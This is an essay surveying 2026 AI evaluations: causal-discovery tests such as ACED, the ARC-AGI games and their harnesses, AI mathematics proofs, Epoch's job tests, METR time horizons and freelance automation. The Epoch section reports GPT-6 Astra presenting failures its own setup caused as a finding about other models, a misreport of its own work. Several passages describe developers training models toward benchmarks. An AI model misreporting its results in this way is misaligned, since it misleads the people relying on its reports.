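For experimenting, there is at least one small test that both people and models have taken. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a machine and four objects, some of which can switch the machine on. Under one rule, any of these objects is enough. Under the other, the machine needs all of them at once. The player tries whatever combinations they like, then has to name the right objects and the rule. These are the numbers who got everything right:

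| | Any one object is enough | All needed together |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on the harder rule, but they chose those performers for having perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the adults as a whole, and in the trials it solved, it needed about as many tests as they did.

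CausaLab is a harder test, in which a hidden set of equations links up to seven properties of a crystal and the agent has to predict the frequency of a second crystal that obeys the same equations. Yang and colleagues also score the agent's proposed causal network from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the real one. With six properties and only existing measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its network scored 0.47. When it could also run experiments, it predicted correctly 80% of the time and its network scored 0.80.

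Yang and colleagues conclude from the gap that an agent can predict well without understanding the cause. That's fair, but the agent could see all the other properties of the second crystal, so it needed only the equation for frequency and could ignore how the other properties affect each other. Their more worrying result is that agents stopped early, leaving about half of their experiments unused. Failed runs usually ended with a theory that contradicted the agent's own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-property crystals from 48% to 60%.

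### Repairing a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind. In its main suite, ACED-Repair, an agent takes charge of a fish farm, data centre, battery factory or other production system whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix.

A hidden causal model determines the result of every experiment. Some controls, which Chen and colleagues call levers, act on the cause. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. Chen and colleagues use realistic names but assign the causal roles at random, so recalling facts about fish farms doesn't help.

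In one greenhouse, weekly yield is about 690 grams per square metre. The irrigation system runs about 12.1 times a day, when the best frequency is 25.6. This causes a hidden shortage of micronutrients, which damages the leaves, and dead leaf tissue is the visible sign. Canopy temperature and soil moisture go up and down with yield, but only because hidden differences between planting cohorts affect all three. Any gardener would expect soil moisture to matter here, and it doesn't. A successful investigation might go like this:

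1. The agent measures 400 units as they currently run and finds that canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with yield.
2. It changes one control at a time, each time on a fresh batch of 400 units. More frequent irrigation raises the yield.
3. It tries several higher frequencies and finds that yield peaks near 25.6, at about 1,040 grams.
4. It recommends that frequency. It also names dead leaf tissue as the sign of the hidden cause, lists temperature and soil moisture as decoys, and states that raising the frequency helps.

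The score for the fix is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

B = (output with the recommended fix − output with no change) / (output with the best fix − output with no change)

A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If 25.6 is the best fix in this greenhouse, the recommendation has to bring a typical unit to at least 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 grams. The causal account must separately average at least 0.8 across its marks for the sign, the decoys and the direction of each lever. An agent that named only one of the two decoys but got the rest right would pass this part with a score of (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83.

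GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in 43% of the 54 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. These three figures are averages of three runs, and single runs varied a lot. Sol, for example, passed 43%, 22% and 31% of the same worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights stayed below 4%.

### One cause too many

Models found working fixes more often than they could explain them. Counting only the fix, the success rates depend heavily on what makes the world difficult:

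| What makes the world difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause, as in the greenhouse | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control changes the reported output but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| A control helps only at a middling dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| A correlated variable looks like the cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
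| The records leave out some cases systematically | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The Opus results in this table come from a larger set of 540 worlds. For the GPT-6 models, each row covers 18 attempts, so 6% is one success.

The last two rows are related, because the subgroup worlds also contain a second cause that needs its own fix. Opus wrote the right rule for treating the subgroups three times but always left out the fix for the other cause. The row on combinations shows that the GPT-6 models can combine controls, so they seem to fail because they stop looking after finding one cause. That would fit the early stopping in CausaLab.

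The GPT-6 models' failures elsewhere rarely came from testing the wrong things. They tried the right levers in the helpful direction in about 90% of worlds, but ran a working fix in only about half. Opus tested a lever on its own in only 59% of worlds. Across all 12 models, agents that had run a working fix almost always recommended it.

A simple script did nearly as well as the best model at finding fixes. It measures one batch, ranks the settings by their correlation with output, tests the top three in both directions and then looks for the best dose. With the same 15 experiments, it fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, but it was bad at naming the mechanism and solved none of the worlds in the last two rows. Still, a working fix in ACED-Repair is better evidence of methodical searching than of deep causal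 understanding.

The models' scores also depend partly on the harness. Agents see only their latest result, their own notes and whatever they retrieve with code. When Chen and colleagues showed Astra the full history of its investigation, it passed 56% of the worlds, up from 41% in its first run. Doubling the number of experiments raised Opus's pass rate from 17% to 30%.

### The same models on stated questions

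ACED's other suite, ACED-Query, gives the agent a question to answer. The easier questions ask, for example, whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these right with at least one version of the agent software. The main set asks for all the causes of something, or for a decision such as which treatment helps without harming a protected group. Opus reached 94% on it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%. Gemini scored this high despite doing very poorly at repairing greenhouses.

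Astra has the opposite profile. It leads ACED-Repair but comes 13th of 17 on the main set of ACED-Query, where its score ranges from 41% to 77% depending on the agent software. The format of ACED-Query probably hurts Astra more than the causal content does, since Astra came first on CausalDS's realistic exam, which also consists of stated causal questions. ACED-Query allows only four turns per question, and Astra scored lowest with the software that splits the work into separate stages, the same software that gave Opus its best score. A claim that one model reasons about causes better than another needs to specify the task and the software.

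### No human scores

No people took either suite of ACED, so Astra's 43% does not show a gap between Astra and people. The only human data in ACED are one annotator's labels for 48 steps of the models' work, which were used to check an automatic grader. Most adults would probably do badly, because the task requires statistics and many will not have come across confounders. An experienced engineer might do much better, or might waste experiments on soil moisture. People are most likely to have a real advantage in the worlds with two causes, but 15 experiments may be too few for them as well. Testing a few dozen people on the 54 worlds would show how they compare, and would be inexpensive compared with training a model.

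Other comparisons with people measure how closely models' answers resemble human ones, not how good the reasoning is. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) tested whether models "explain away", for example by judging that a sprinkler is less likely to have been on once they learn that rain made the lawn wet. GPT-4o and Claude 3 did this at least partly, as people do, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared models with 48 students on similar questions. The questions don't give enough information for a single correct answer, so the results can't show whether people or models reason better.

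### Practice on simulated systems

Causal questions about the real world rarely have the checkable answers that make training on mathematics work, but questions about a simulation do.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time. Changing a variable and rerunning the program shows what would have happened if that variable had been different. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on systems whose variables had nonsense names, starting with two variables and working up to eight. On new systems of the same kind, its score rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. On systems with medical content, it rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, but GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, so a large part of the skill did not carry over. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much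 from practising on systems it had written itself as from practising on systems written by GPT-5.

CauSim gives the model the rules of each system. In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) instead trained an agent to investigate a simulator and find a hidden change from noisy and confounded data. Imitating good examples raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 0.159 to 0.637, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 0.757. This was higher than the score of every model they compared it with that had only received instructions for the task, including leading commercial ones. Because only the trained model had practised this kind of task, the result shows that the skill can be learned, but it doesn't show that the smaller model reasons better in general.

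*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions about causal networks. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled new kinds of question better than those trained by imitation, but only for some combinations of model size and training questions. To benefit from reinforcement learning, a model had to be fairly competent at the start, presumably because it gets no reward to learn from unless it sometimes finds a right answer.

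## Experiments on learning in unfamiliar environments

The agent in *TRACE* beat leading commercial models at a kind of investigation that only it had practised. Because systems can practise like this, François Chollet prefers to measure how quickly a system learns something new. His three ARC-AGI tests are meant to do that with tasks the system has not seen before.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids at most 30 cells wide. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third test, people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle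 and 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for a long time. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, and making language models bigger hardly helped. Scores rose after OpenAI released models in late 2024 that reason at length before answering. In early December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified solved only 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

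Some of this rise probably comes from practice. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the test's codes for those colors, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data, though it couldn't tell whether that was deliberate. A developer can also have a model write puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After a few million rounds, the model is familiar with this kind of puzzle even if it has never seen the hidden ones.

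### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that a bucket can turn and pick up paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so that a player needs only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and creatures with goals.

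To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

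level score = (baseline actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The score for a game is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, and unfinished levels lower the maximum possible score. In a game with six levels, a player who matches the baseline on the first five and never finishes the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 71%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer before each one.

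ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people finished each one. In the records in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%, whereas Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says that people reliably score 90% or more.

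*momom2's shortform* compares the human figure to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That seems a fair criticism of the "100%". But leaving out everyone who failed also makes the baseline harder to match, so a model that reaches it has done considerably better than the average person tested.

### From half a percent to a hundred

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The test stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a system that finished every level would score at least 4%. Opus must therefore have failed nearly every level.

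ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of two models that did no better. The models usually noticed what a key did but didn't use that to work out how the game worked. By its sixth move in the bucket game, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the bucket and which one dipped it, but it never connected the two. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. Opus also got through the first level of one game with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then stuck to that idea on the second level, where it no longer worked.

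Scores then rose quickly. Until September, ARC Prize published one official score for each model. Since then it has used two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
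| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most other models score far lower. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it learned about grid puzzles helped little in the games.

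### What the two harnesses change

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so at each turn it has no access to earlier text unless the harness sends it again. Models such as Astra first write reasoning that the user doesn't see, and then a short reply.

The Standard harness passes the model's replies on to the next turn but not its private reasoning, so the model has to work out the game again at each move from a record of past moves and any notes in its replies. OpenAI examined the official harness in July and found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold about 42 pictures at most.

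The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it summarises the conversation with the developer's own method, called compaction, whereas the July harness cut off the beginning. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

OpenAI tried both features on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on hidden games, so the figures don't show which model is better. The same article reports that Chollet considers a harness built for the benchmark unfair but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

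A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one public game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Most of the skill in the first result presumably came from the people who built the harness rather than from the model.

Astra's result came from both a much better model and the harness, the software around it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the harness, which is about half right. Changing the harness added 37 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features in OpenAI's test, and on the Standard harness Astra scored eight times as much as Sol had in July.

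ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Oddly, with effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting really means no private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and the gain must have come from how it handles the rest of the history. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize didn't test the features separately and normally runs each setting once, but it would be easy to check.

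ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, which discards a model's thoughts after every move. This is a strange demand in one respect, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down before it forgets everything else. Fable 5.2 seems to be better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra scores higher with the adapter.

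### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that won would need to explore much more than a person.

The comparison makes Astra look slightly better than it should. ARC Prize paid its human testers for finishing games, however many moves they took, so they lost nothing by pressing a key to see what happened. The comparison also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

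Astra's notes may be more interesting than its score. It invented a shorthand for each game. In one, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two mechanisms in a particular order. The numbers 8 and 10 are the mechanisms' colour codes. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. The models that ARC Prize examined in spring did not write notes this precise.

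ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. People had no such tools, so Astra's scores in this harness aren't comparable with theirs. The run is still very direct evidence about causal models, because Astra changed things, saw the results, wrote down the rules and tested them.

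It also casts some doubt on the diagnosis from spring. ARC Prize had found that GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well do that even if it understands the game well.

### Why the organisers do not call it AGI

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it repeated this when Astra got a perfect or nearly perfect score. Its main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal. Real work is seldom like that, and neither was ACED, where Astra had to deal with noisy data and confounders and failed in most of the worlds.

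ARC Prize's position is consistent if passing ARC-AGI-3 is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, and no set of 55 games could confirm that a system meets it. The position can still look like moving the goalposts, because in April Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the test as an alarm, and ARC Prize called its human data the "receipt" for its claim that AGI did not exist yet.

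ARC Prize has no test that a system could pass and thereby count as AGI. Chollet's criterion is that AGI will be here when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should follow in early 2027 and will require genuinely new ideas. Ordinary people may not find it easy to come up with those. If they fail the test too, a machine's failure will be only weak evidence that it isn't AGI.

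### Training for the test

A reader of Alberto's newsletter objected that developers always beat such benchmarks by building large collections of similar games and training on them. A high score would then reflect this practice rather than an ability to learn new games quickly.

The usual reply is that the official scores come from hidden games. ARC Prize has published only 25 of the 135 games. It uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. It designed the hidden games to have different mechanics from the public ones, and developers must agree not to keep any test data. ARC Prize admits in its testing policy that some leakage is possible, since the games pass through the developers' servers.

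Keeping the test games hidden prevents memorisation, but developers can still train systems on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists this as a way to raise a score without improving at anything else. The benchmark's December competition suggests that preparation can raise scores a lot. Entrants had months to prepare for the format, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on hidden games with an open-source system that runs offline. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's summer entry as a small language model that treats each game as a programming problem.

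Only the developers know what Astra and its rivals practised on. Outside researchers can't easily investigate because the hidden games are not available for general academic use, as *Schema* (2026) notes. ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden games, but it describes the hidden games as harder in its paper and the public ones as harder in its testing policy. Until this is settled, the gap between the two scores is difficult to interpret.

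I would be surprised if practice explained everything, which is not the same as

 having evidence that it doesn't. A fair check would be a new kind of game that no developer has had time to prepare for.

### Notes and lasting memory

The gap between the two harnesses shows how much a model's performance depends on what it can remember, but it concerns only one of a language model's two kinds of memory. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, hold what it knows permanently. Its context window holds the text it is currently reading, including its instructions, the record of the game and its own notes.

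Astra kept everything it learned about a game in its context window. Its weights did not change during play, so if it played the same game later without its notes, it would have to start again. ARC Prize sometimes uses "continual learning" to mean carrying a lesson from one level to the next, but Astra did no continual learning in the usual, lasting sense.

Notes can outlast a game if the harness saves them. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that edits its own store of skills and memories as it plays, and reviews the store whenever it loses a game or completes a level. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the 2026 paper prize with a related method, which keeps a complete history of the game and lets the model search it with code. Astra also did better in ACED, which isn't a game, when it could see its full history.

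Well-organized notes may be all a model needs for many jobs. But the model has to find and reread the right note each time, and a summary may have left out a detail that later matters. Some skills are also hard to write down, and a person who has played fifty of these games can approach the next one without looking up how.

The alternative is to change the weights, which ARC contestants have done since 2024. In test-time training, a program briefly trains a model on the few examples in a puzzle before the model answers. This method reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, and it helped a 4-billion-parameter model win the 2025 contest with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, an extreme case, works without pretraining. It starts with 76,000 random weights, trains for about 20 minutes on each puzzle, and solves 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 set.

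A network can learn a new rule from a handful of examples by changing its weights, as CompressARC does. But CompressARC starts afresh with every puzzle, so it carries nothing it learned from one to the next. Keeping the changes is harder because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The best evidence from 2026 shows that, within a single game, the leading models learn in fewer actions than most of the people who finished it. But the ARC-AGI scores can't show whether the models get better from one game to the next, or from one month to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues' test does cover lasting memory, but it has no official scores for 2026 models.

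ARC Prize could test fairly cheaply whether playing some games helps a model learn new ones. It could give a model the hidden games one after another, let it keep any information from earlier games, and check whether it needs fewer actions in the later games than a model that starts each one fresh. The human testers played about nine games in a session, so ARC Prize's records may already show how much people improve from game to game.

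## What AI systems do in research and paid work

Researchers invented the puzzles, games and broken greenhouses described so far in order to test AI. Research and paid work supply problems that people already wanted solved, so success there is better evidence of useful ability. That evidence is also harder to interpret, because people usually help the AI and nobody controls the conditions.

### Results in mathematics

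On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of the company's Claude model. Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers, and Riemann guessed that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. This would limit how far the count of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

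Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people had ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, after confirming that it proved the actual hypothesis without extra assumptions and running it through several independent checking programs. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

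By Alpöge's account, Claude did much of the hardest work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of collaboration, in which he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms.

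Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, AI was not needed to solve the problem.

OpenAI had released another major proof on 26 October. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is computer-checked, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The result settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

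On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One concerns linear programming, finding the best plan under simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. OpenAI's system found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof assistant Lean has checked the disproof. The clearest human contribution came earlier, from the people who posed these questions and spent decades on them. Francisco Santos, for example, refuted a stricter version of the Hirsch conjecture in 2010.

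According to the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. That gives some support to the view that AI only recombines what people have already written. But in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Keating calls the proof of the full hypothesis a very big leap forward, and says its approach looked completely different to him at first glance. These results are far above what almost any mathematician achieves, but they are much weaker evidence of breadth because they are all in mathematics.

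### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests whether models can do its employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

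Epoch graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, both 65%. In November Epoch tested six models again, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

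As Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, and a manager would have sent every one of these pieces of work back. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model does 65% of the job.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Fable 5.1 had many examples to copy when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In November, models still reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred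 their own work to better work by people.

Astra made a causal error in the pilot experiment. It attributed the missing answers to the models' lack of ability, when its own setting had caused them. It had done well on many explicit causal questions, but here nobody had asked it whether something other than ability could explain the missing answers.

The test is harsh in one way, since even a good employee's first draft often comes back with comments. A person also remembers those comments for the next draft, but a model without lasting memory can't unless somebody saves them. But Fable 5.1 usually gets a basic charting task right in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates that step.

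### Two days of work, half the time

METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures models in units of human working time. It gives a model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and finds the length of task that the model completes half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The standard calculation fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

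All of these values except the last come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
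| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

A model with a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, fails half of the tasks of that length. If b is 1, the same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours, and 90% of the time only on tasks of up to an hour and three quarters. Those shorter times are more relevant to an employer who needs reliable work.

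The recent values are also very uncertain. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Its estimate of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Mythos Preview was at the upper edge of what the tasks could measure. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger still. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

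Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. The later rise did not, so it represents more progress than the same multiple did before. Forecasters who extend the trend need to allow for this.

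The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that are easy to check. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other people, that their goals may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Fable 5.1 made mistakes in a chart that would take a designer at Epoch far less than 16 hours to draw.

### Work that clients pay for

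The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that freelancers had been paid to do, including architecture, animation, audio editing and web apps. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good.

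The best agent in the first round automated 2.5% of the 240 freelance projects. About eight months later, Fable 5 automated 16%, or about 39 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Opus 4.8 managed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best rate has grown rapidly from a low base, and newer models may well do better. Still, a client who gave Fable 5 all 240 projects would have been worse off with about five in six of them.

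The index includes a lot of visual and audio work, where language models are weaker, so it probably understates what they can do in an office. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, covers 44 occupations and gives much higher scores. But Mercor, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, extended it with tasks that it keeps private, and the scores fell:

| Model | Public version | Mercor's version |
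|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that alone wouldn't explain why Fable 5 went from last of the five to first. One possible reason is that some developers had trained their models on tasks more like the public ones. Mercor has an interest in showing that public tests are unreliable, but the pattern fits what ARC Prize found about practice on its puzzles.

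Reliability is a separate problem. One benchmark tests whether models can find and combine figures from spreadsheets and reports, for instance to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, and somebody would still need to check every answer to find the wrong ones.

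### Robots

None of the work described so far is physical, but some definitions of AGI include physical work. Recent evidence on this comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double GPT-6 Astra's 29.8% and Fable 5.1's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for some of the robotics tasks the model can do.

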